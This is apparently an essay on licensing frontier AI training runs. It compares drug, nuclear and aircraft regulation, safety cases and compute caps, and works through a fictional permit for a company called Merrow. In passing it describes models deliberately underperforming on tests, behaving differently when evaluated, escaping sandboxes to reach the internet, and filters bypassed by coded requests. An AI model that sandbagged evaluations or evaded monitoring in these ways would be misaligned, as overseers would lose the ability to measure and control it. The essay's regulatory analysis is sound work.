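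It is hard to define the product when licensing AI. A model's risks can change when another company fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and the regulator then has to decide whether the model needs a new approval. Differences between versions also make evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but regulators may learn little about one version of a model from an incident with another. The company that deploys a model may not have trained it and may lack the information to test it properly.

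A deeper problem is uncertainty about the harms. Drug regulators can measure liver damage and use large trials to estimate how often a drug causes it. With AI, experts may be able to describe a possible harm but have no basis for estimating its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Other harms may not have occurred to anyone. Red-teaming only partly helps, because testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

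A copied model can also injure people in countries that refused to approve it, whereas a bad drug mostly injures the people who take it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs. Theft is another concern, because a model that fails a safety test may still be worth stealing, while a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused. This leads them to ask, without settling the question, whether a company should need approval for a large training run, for some changes after pretraining, or for operating a data center that holds the model.

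They say the two greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous testing and limits on development, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval. Large training runs need so many chips that data centers could detect them, and the cost may keep the number of developers manageable. They suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, before deciding whether to require approval. US drug law developed in a similar way. Congress let the government remove bad drugs from the market in 1906, added safety review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. The FDA also learned to accept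 early measurements, such as tumor growth, in place of outcomes that take years to observe, such as death. An AI regulator would need an early measurement that reliably predicts later danger, and pretraining loss is not reliable enough.

As Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the weakness of gradual learning is that the worst harms may be hard to recover from. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts how Congress acted in the 1930s after a liquid medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. A country might not be able to recover from its first AI disaster and write a better law.

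### A weaker finding first

A reactor's main danger begins when its fuel is loaded, and AI training has no equivalent moment. An AI regulator could still make one finding before training and another before release if it divided the questions between them differently from the NRC. Before training, it would need strong assurance that the security of the weights, the limits on what the model can access, and the monitoring would protect people from the unfinished model. It could accept weaker assurance that the finished model will be fit to release, as long as it kept the power to refuse the release.

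With this division, the regulator would rely less on the capability forecast, using it only to help determine how strong the security needs to be. It could allow for forecasting error by requiring extra security.

A construction permit also lists open safety questions and a date for answering them. Calendar dates would work poorly for AI training because a run may go faster than planned. Deadlines could instead depend on the run's progress. For example, before the run uses half its planned computation, or before the model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, the developer might have to show that it can detect a model underperforming on purpose.

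Some questions have no credible deadline. Engineers can estimate how long it takes to test a new fuel, but nobody knows when researchers will be able to verify a model's goals. A regulator that applied the NRC's standard of reasonable assurance would have to refuse a permit that depended on such research. Listing the question would still be useful because it would record what the developer does not know.

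### The clock, and the people to run it

An application to begin testing a new drug in people, called an IND, takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA objects. A similar deadline could work for AI training, because it would delay a run by weeks rather than years. The main risk is that the regulator will be too busy to object in time.

*Certified Safe* explains that a 1938 US law also set a short deadline for drug sales, giving the FDA only 60 days to stop an unsafe drug. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress gave the agency 180 days and ended automatic approval for sale. First trials still start by default. This distinction is sensible because a problem the FDA misses in an IND may harm a few volunteers, while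 a mistake about a marketing application could harm millions.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would set a default for the riskier stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Khan proposes either matching funding to the number of evaluations or giving a late evaluator a time-limited extension. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days after OpenAI's plan, would let the government block dangerous deployments.

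Khan puts the center's funding under the Obernolte-Trahan draft at about $100 million a year. If each specialist cost $500,000 including equipment, this would pay for 200, or 40 for each of the roughly five frontier developers. Hiring them may be harder than paying for the computation, because AI companies can offer much higher salaries. Many would have to come from the companies they would evaluate, and some would hope to return. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and no comparable profession exists for AI.

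Khan suggests that because there are so few developers, the government could evaluate models itself instead of waiting for a market of certified private evaluators. This would probably be quicker, and it would avoid having companies pay their own examiners. But Khan warns against overriding state laws before the federal evaluators are ready. Agreeing on definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

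A deadline for reviewing applications could work for training permits if the regulator could put an application on hold for missing information and if a missed deadline triggered one fixed extension. Without a limit on extensions, an agency could effectively ban training by never finishing its reviews, without having to defend a refusal.

### Small steps and a way to stop

Researchers can raise a drug's dose in steps, and AI training divides into steps just as easily because developers already save checkpoints. *Certified Safe* proposes a licensing process based mainly on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any planned training run above a large compute threshold:

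1. Before training, the developer obtains a training authorization. This specifies the model, a timeline and estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and confirms that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
2. During monitored training, the regulator and the developer write a "certification basis", a list of requirements for legal deployment. The developer plans experiments to test each requirement.
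3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks whether the model meets the requirements.
4. If it does, the regulator issues a card stating how the developer can deploy the model and what safety measures must continue.

*Certified Safe* also recommends estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints to learn how unpredictable and manageable the training is. Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will score 20% on a hacking test a quarter of the way through training, 30% at the halfway point and 40% at three-quarters. The model scores 22% at the first checkpoint and 41% at the second, which is already above the forecast for the third. The regulator could then require the developer to pause training, revise its forecast and strengthen its security before continuing.

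Checkpoint tests often make an unfinished model look weaker than it is, because it has not yet learned to follow instructions and because the last part of pretraining can improve it quickly. Testers would need to give each checkpoint a short version of the later training before measuring it. The run would also have to pause for the most important tests, because a ten-week run that continued at a steady pace during two weeks of testing would use another fifth of its computation before the results arrived.

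Steps also protect people less well in AI training than in a drug trial. A small first dose limits the number of people at risk and the harm to each, but anyone who steals a checkpoint gets all the capabilities the model has at that point. Stopping a run also requires somebody to notice the problem, which took OpenAI months in the message board case. Steps are still the most useful of the older tools for AI, because they let the regulator replace part of the forecast with measurements before the run is over. They would have to continue through reinforcement learning, when much of the capability may appear.

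The certification basis is a less certain improvement. Writing it during training lets officials learn from the early checkpoints, but the developer then starts spending money before it knows the requirements for release. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements, and designing reliable experiments for them, among its main challenges.

### Criteria set in advance

Under a combined license, the NRC decides before construction which tests a finished reactor must pass. AI companies have begun to do something similar for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe when each company would halt a deployment.

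Capability tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A model that completes a difficult hacking task has the skill, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or it may behave differently during tests. A regulator can reasonably stop a training run because of a high score, but should not clear a model on low scores alone.

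Capability criteria also go out of date quickly, so the excess detail that caused trouble at Vogtle would be an even bigger problem for AI. Security criteria should last longer. For example, a rule that two people must approve any transfer of the weights means the same thing for every model, and an inspector can check it.

### A forecast followed by monitoring

Air permit rules let a power plant's owner act on its own forecast and measure the emissions afterward. This approach depends on reliable measurement and a remedy that works after the fact. Data centers can measure the computation used in AI training by recording how many chips a developer uses and for how long, but there is no comparable way to measure capability. A remedy may also come too late, since adding security after a model's weights are stolen does not recover them.

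A regulator can therefore reasonably use a developer's own forecast to decide how closely to watch a training run, but the forecast is a poor reason to exempt the run from basic security. Developers should also have to test models they predict will be harmless. This would avoid the gap in the air rules, which let some owners avoid monitoring by forecasting a small enough increase in emissions.

### Amendments and expiry dates

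Developers often change their plans during training. If they needed approval for every change and waited as long as Vogtle's owner did, many training runs would be over before the regulator answered. The FDA's rule for amendments is much faster, but it lets sponsors raise doses with little review. The AI equivalent of raising a dose would be adding a large amount of reinforcement learning to a run whose approved plan included none.

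An AI regulator could sort changes to a training run into categories by their likely effect on capability. A developer could replace faulty chips without telling the regulator, use slightly more computation after notifying it, and add a new training method only after submitting a new forecast. Companies would dispute the boundaries between categories, but even poorly chosen boundaries would do less damage than requiring approval for every change, as long as checkpoint tests continued after each one.

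Expiry dates would be easy to adopt, and a training permit needs one because the forecast it is based on becomes outdated. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 to 6 a year, a developer using 10^26 operations six months after the forecast could achieve what would have taken 1.7 to 2.4 times as many operations when it was made. A permit could last only a few months and cover a fixed amount of computation, and the regulator would have to review a new forecast before extending it.

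| Tool | What it needs | Would it work for AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker finding first, stricter one later | A period when the project is harmless | Only for questions about release; security needs a strong finding before training |
| Open safety questions with deadlines | Research that can finish on time | Partly; deadlines should depend on progress, and some questions have no credible deadline |
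| Default clock with a power to hold | Enough staff to object in time | Yes, if a late review extends the wait for a fixed period |
| Staged exposure with stopping rules | Tests that reveal danger between stages | Yes, though each checkpoint needs full security |
| Preset acceptance criteria | Knowing what to test | Well for security, poorly for proving that a model is safe |
| Forecast followed by monitoring | An independent meter and a remedy that works later | Well for computation, poorly as an exemption from security |
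| Amendments for changed plans | A workable line between small and large changes | Yes, if only large changes need approval |
| Expiry dates | A regulator willing to let permits lapse | Yes |

### Safety cases

A regulator could also let a company choose how to show that its work is safe. The company would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The operator writes the safety case, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

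An AI company might argue that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and support this with an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it. If the model did help them, the company would have to argue instead that its filters would stop such requests. The company could not run the experiment before training, so an argument that the model will lack a dangerous skill would be only as reliable as the forecast of the model's capabilities. An argument about how the company will protect the model's weights would not depend on that forecast.

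Some people in the AI industry want progress to depend on safety cases. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a version in which a company may deploy a model only after making a persuasive case that people can keep it under control and that it is safe to use. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

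Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks this would target the wrong thing and come too late. A spy could steal a company's methods and use them to build a dangerous model even if the company never built one itself. Westover compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious by giving something up.

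Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgments without a principled basis while companies pressed them for approval. Westover expects auditors would often give in, so companies would continue dangerous work with official permission.

A training permit would partly address the complaint about timing, because it applies earlier and can require a company to secure its methods as well as its weights. But it would make the evidence problem worse, because auditors would have no finished model to examine.

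### Limiting research instead

Westover would have the government temporarily limit research that makes AI more capable. For example, the government could bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computation they use for that research at 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or even at zero. Westover would use the time to improve security, develop a science of risk assessment and seek an international ban on building more powerful AI until researchers know how to do it safely.

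Larsen and Dean (2026) describe the version based on computation in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and the companies would move computation from capability research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its computation for capability research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think this alone would most likely not prevent AI from taking control, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable.

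A cap on research has a large advantage over a permit based on predicted capabilities, because nobody has to forecast what a model will be able to do. But an auditor has to tell capability research from other work. In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that their basic auditing method would not be robust enough against companies that tried to evade it, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computation, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could really be using 21%.

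A percentage cap also allows more research computation as companies buy more chips. A company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its computation would be using as much for research as before once its total computation had grown about 4.3-fold. A limit fixed at a percentage of 2026 spending would avoid this, at least until chips became cheaper.

### The reply to the critics

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking the internal use of models to reallocating compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment. In response, elifland and romeo, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), compare caps on compute for AI research with rules that delay or freeze the use of new models for that research. They consider caps about as good or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more lasting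 benefits.

Risk assessment also gives companies an incentive for safety that a cap lacks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that a good risk-based system would give companies a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and would let them move faster when they had a strong safety case. The project considers such a system ideal if implemented well, but less robust to a malicious or incompetent government because it relies on subjective judgments.

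Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI, and that AI can help defend against carelessly built systems. On this view, a drawback of a uniform cap is that it restricts careful companies as much as careless ones. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

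*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) raises a different doubt about cutting capability research. It models a company that divides its computation among capability research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computation from customers to early safety research would reduce that chance to 51%, and a 25% chance would fall to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most about one percentage point better. These results depend on assumed risks and an assumed payoff to safety research, which nobody has measured, so they justify examining where the computation comes from but not leaving capability research alone.

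Westover is probably right that nobody can yet prove a highly capable model safe. In principle, a regulator would then refuse approval, so much of the objection rests on a prediction that regulators will give in to companies. Nuclear licensing boards almost never refused a finished plant, which partly supports that prediction. But companies would put similar pressure on the officials who decide what counts as capability research. A permit and a cap also address different dangers, since a company with poor security could still train a dangerous model within a cap, and companies could keep improving their methods between permitted runs.

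### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to reach the frontier. The burden on startups depends on the threshold and on who pays. If an application cost $10 million to prepare, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 10% to a $100 million run. A new company would also have fewer earlier models to base its forecasts on. Westover warns that safety cases could add favoritism, because auditors without a clear standard might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

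A regulator may also benefit from having few companies to oversee. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works partly because of oligopoly, since a few large companies are easier to watch and can afford compliance departments. If cheaper methods let dozens of small developers train powerful models, the regulator would have more applications to review and more runs to detect. It might then prefer rules that keep newcomers out, even if no established company had lobbied for them.

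A high threshold would spare most startups, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can probably afford an application. Established companies may gain more from helping to write the tests. Khan considers this a more lasting source of influence than the law itself, because whoever defines a benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. The government will need the companies' expertise, but it can publish the methods, have independent experts check them and make the final decision itself.

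## What would a permit to train a frontier model look like in practice?

No government has issued a permit to train an AI model, so this section uses an invented example. In it, a company called Merrow asks an agency for permission to train a new model. The agency's rules combine the older licensing tools that seem most likely to work for AI.

The agency scores models on an index that combines many tests, and one point is about the same size as a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company may hold a model scoring above 200 only if its security can stop skilled government hackers. Merrow can keep out criminals but not those hackers. Its best model so far scores 181.

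### The application

Merrow's application has six parts:

1. A training plan. The model will have 400 billion weights and train on 30 trillion tokens of text, which takes about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning will use up to 2.8 × 10^25 more, for a total of 10^26.
2. A forecast loss of 0.84, based on 30 small runs and measured on text that only the agency's evaluators can see.
3. A forecast capability score of 192, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Merrow thinks there is a 90% chance that the score will fall between about 184 and 200.
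4. Open safety questions. Merrow does not yet know whether it could detect the model doing badly on a test on purpose. It promises an answer before the run is half finished, and by April 30 at the latest. It also has to show, before reinforcement learning starts and by May 31, that its monitoring would catch the model trying to reach the internet. A third question, whether the model's goals are what Merrow intended, has no date because nobody could credibly give one.
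5. Security measures. Two people must approve any transfer of the weights, the training computers have no internet connection, and an outside team will try to break in before the run begins on March 1.
6. A schedule of checkpoint tests, with the scores Merrow expects.

| Share of computation used | Expected score | Standard deviation of the projected final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the application) | | 5 |
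| 25% | 171 | 4 |
| 50% | 180 | 3 |
| 72%, when pretraining ends | 186 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 192 | 2 |

Before each test, Merrow puts a copy of the checkpoint through a short version of the later training. If the copy scores 3 points higher than expected, the projected final score rises by 3, to 195.

The last figure in the table is nonzero because even a finished model's score is uncertain. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 on its index, with a 90% range of 151.5 to 158.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer method that gives the index better-justified ranges.

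### The arithmetic of the margin

Merrow's forecast is 8 points below the limit. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the agency can calculate the chance that the model will end up over the limit:

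chance of passing the limit = 1 − Φ(m ÷ s)

Here m is the margin, s is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. For Merrow, m ÷ s is 1.6 and the chance is about 5.5%. If s were 10 instead of 5, the chance would be about 21%. With s at 5, Merrow would need a margin of about 11.6 points to reduce the chance to 1%.

The result depends heavily on s, which Merrow supplied itself. The methods that Pimpale and colleagues tested typically missed by 8 to 20 percentage points. Percentage points aren't directly comparable to index points, but the agency should still check how Merrow's earlier forecasts turned out before accepting an s of 5. Merrow could also understate its forecast. If its researchers expected 195 but reported 192, the true chance would be about 16%.

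A risk of 5.5% also adds up. Five developers that each train two large models a year would need ten permits. If each permit carried a 5.5% risk and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false clearance would be:

1 − 0.945^10 = 43%

### What a wider margin costs

The agency could demand a wider margin, but it would then refuse more harmless runs. Suppose it receives 20 applications with forecasts 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 points below the limit, all with a standard deviation of 5:

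| Required margin | Runs approved | Expected false clearances | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 17 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 8 points | 13 | 0.15 | 5.4 |
| 12 points | 9 | 0.02 | 9.3 |

Raising the required margin from 4 points to 8 blocks about six harmless runs for each one that would have exceeded the limit. Raising it from 8 to 12 blocks about 30 harmless runs for each one. The agency should therefore go to 12 only if a model over the limit with weak security would do at least 30 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is probably true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A refused company could also improve its security and apply again, so a false alarm need not end the project.

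### Why the risk is probably higher than 5.5%

Under the bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare. In AI, most forecasts may be close while a few miss badly because someone found a better training method. Anthropic calculated that, on its own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the trend of the company's earlier models and Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. An error of 5.8 points would use up most of Merrow's margin.

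Suppose one run in ten uses a new method that raises s from 5 to 15, and the agency cannot tell in advance which runs will use it. Merrow's chance of exceeding the limit is then about 8%. The relative increase is larger for a company with the supposedly safe margin of 11.6 points, whose risk rises from 1% to about 3%. That company would need a margin of about 19 points to bring its risk back to 1%.

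The errors may also be lopsided, because developers keep new methods that work in the training plan and usually drop those that fail. Measurement uncertainty can be lopsided too. Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro extends 4.4 points above the estimate but only 2.5 below.

Applicants' forecast errors are also likely to be correlated. Progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, and Epoch estimates the yearly gain at 14 points with these models and 6 with others. A forecaster in late 2024 who expected the older methods to continue would have been about 8 points too low after a year, an error as large as Merrow's whole margin. Every other applicant using the same assumption would have made the same mistake.

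If all ten permits shared one error, the chance of at least one false clearance would be 5.5% instead of 43%. But when it happened, all ten models would exceed the limit, probably before the agency had found the cause. The expected number of false clearances is 0.55 either way. An agency that judged its rules by the number of years without a failure could therefore think they were working until ten failures occurred in one year.

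### What a checkpoint test changes

Under a rule that capped the risk at 1% for the whole run, the agency would have to refuse Merrow. With checkpoint tests, it can allow the first half and decide about the rest using a better forecast.

By the halfway test, s has fallen to 3. The agency orders a halt if the chance of passing the limit is more than 5%, which means a projected final score above 195. Assuming that errors are normal and the tests are honest, the options compare like this:

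| Rule at the halfway test | Chance of a halt | Chance the model passes the limit without a halt |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 5.5% |
| Halt if the projection is above 195 | 23% | 0.5% |
| Halt if the projection is above 193 | 40% | 0.1% |

The middle rule cuts the risk by about 90%, but it gives Merrow nearly a one-in-four chance of having to stop training, usually for a model that would have stayed under the limit. That is still much better for Merrow than being refused a permit, because it can resume a halted run.

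An improvement in s from 5 to 3 is plausible but unproven. Pimpale and colleagues also compared how well different facts about a model predict its benchmark score. The typical error was 14.6 percentage points when predicting from the release date, 10.2 from training computation, and 6.8 from a summary of the model's results on other benchmarks. Using test results therefore made the predictions considerably more accurate, but those results came from finished models, and results from a half-trained model are weaker evidence.

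### The permit

The agency grants the permit on these terms:

1. Merrow may train one model, following its plan and using no more than 10^26 operations.
2. It may replace faulty chips and fix software errors without telling anyone. After notifying the agency, it may move up to 5% of the computation from one stage to another. It needs approval to add computation, introduce a new kind of reinforcement learning or give the model access to new tools.
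3. It must halt the run if the projected final score at the halfway test or later exceeds 195, if the loss falls more than 0.02 below the forecast for that point, or if it misses a deadline for an open safety question. It must also halt if anyone copies the weights without permission or the model gets around a restriction. During a halt, Merrow keeps the weights offline.
4. The agency's evaluators work inside Merrow with the same access as employees. They run the checkpoint tests and can halt the run themselves.
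5. The agency has ten days to answer a request for a change and may extend this once by another ten. If it still has not answered, Merrow may make the change. Merrow may never restart a halted run without written approval.
6. The permit lapses on August 31, or when Merrow has used all the computation. An extension requires a new forecast.
7. When training ends, Merrow may test the model but not release it or use it for its own research. A second decision covers both uses. The agency may refuse either one, and the money Merrow has spent does not count as a reason to approve.

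Loss has a small but useful role because evaluators can measure it every day, long before the next full test. If it is unexpectedly low, they have reason to examine the model more closely. Merrow still has to complete every required step even if the loss matches the forecast.

The term about evaluators may be the easiest to adopt. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), neither of OpenAI's two essays on limits includes outside checks. Such checks matter because a company that ran its own tests could find a reason to repeat any test that came out too high.

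### If the checkpoint score matches the forecast

At the halfway test, Merrow's model scores 180, as expected, so the projected final score stays at 192. With s at 3, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.4%.

Merrow also has to answer its first open question. The evaluators train 20 copies of the model to do badly on purpose and mix them with normal copies. Merrow's detection method identifies 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags one normal copy. The agency accepts this as good enough to continue, but records that a model that learned to do badly on purpose without being deliberately trained to might be harder to catch.

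The run finishes in June, and the model scores 193, almost exactly as forecast. The agency still doesn't know whether the model is safe to release, because the index is a kind of average and a model with that score can be unusually good at one dangerous task. So evaluators test specific skills, such as breaking into networks and helping novices with biology, and try to get past the filters Merrow plans to use.

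They find that the filters fail on some requests written in code. The agency approves internal use with monitoring but refuses release until Merrow fixes the filters. The original forecast would not have revealed this problem.

### If the checkpoint score is too high

Suppose the model scores 186 at the halfway test, 6 points above the forecast. The projected final score rises to 198, and the chance of exceeding the limit is about 25%, so Merrow has to halt the run.

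The unfinished model is still 14 points below the limit, so Merrow's existing security should be adequate for it. The agency has this margin because it acts on the projected score. If it waited until a checkpoint scored 200, Merrow would already have a model it could not properly protect.

The evaluators repeat the test and get a similar result. They find that a new mixture of training data has helped the large model much more than it helped the small ones. Merrow can respond in two ways. It can cut back the planned reinforcement learning. It expects this to lower the final score by 5 points, to 193, which would bring the risk back to about 1%. Or it can improve its security enough to hold a model that scores above 200, which would take eight months. The permit would lapse before then, so Merrow would have to apply again.

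Merrow prefers the first option. The agency should be wary, because the effect of reinforcement learning is one of the hardest things to forecast. The agency could allow the smaller plan if it required an extra test midway through that stage. If the model again did better than expected, Merrow would have to stop until its security was ready.

Halting a run is expensive but realistic. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment used for testing. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman has also cited a pause in September, after a model broke out of its sandbox and reached the internet. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause put the company at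 a real competitive disadvantage. However, OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, whereas Merrow would have no say in either and would probably fight harder over the evidence.

### The weakest term

The checkpoint test is the weakest part of this permit, because so much depends on it and a developer could formally meet the requirement with a poor test, without falsifying any scores.

Giving a model bad tools is one way to make it look less capable than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly twice as many software problems with the best public setup as with the simple one that Pimpale and colleagues used, which had three tools and a limit of 50 messages. The gap was much smaller on hacking problems, probably because far fewer people had tried to get good results on them. A small gap between a basic setup and the best public one may therefore only mean that nobody has worked hard on building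 a better one.

Merrow could also skimp on the short version of the later training, which could make a checkpoint look safe when tested. Judging by the scores in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic's work after pretraining raised scores by as much as 10 points across three Claude Sonnet models, more than Merrow's margin.

Merrow could also manipulate the loss term, though Manheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages it. Merrow would gain little from gaming it under this permit, because the company must undergo the checkpoint test even if its loss is high.

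Having the agency's evaluators run the test removes the most obvious opportunity for abuse, but they would still need Merrow's engineers to help them get the best results. The agency could require Merrow to spend a fixed amount of time and computation on raising the score, and let the evaluators bring in outside specialists. Even tests run in good faith may become less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

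The agency can also penalize Merrow later for a weak test. When the model is finished, evaluators can compare its actual score with the halfway projection. If the score is far higher, the agency can use a larger standard deviation for Merrow's next application. At s = 10, Merrow would need a margin of about 23 points to keep the risk at 1%, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.
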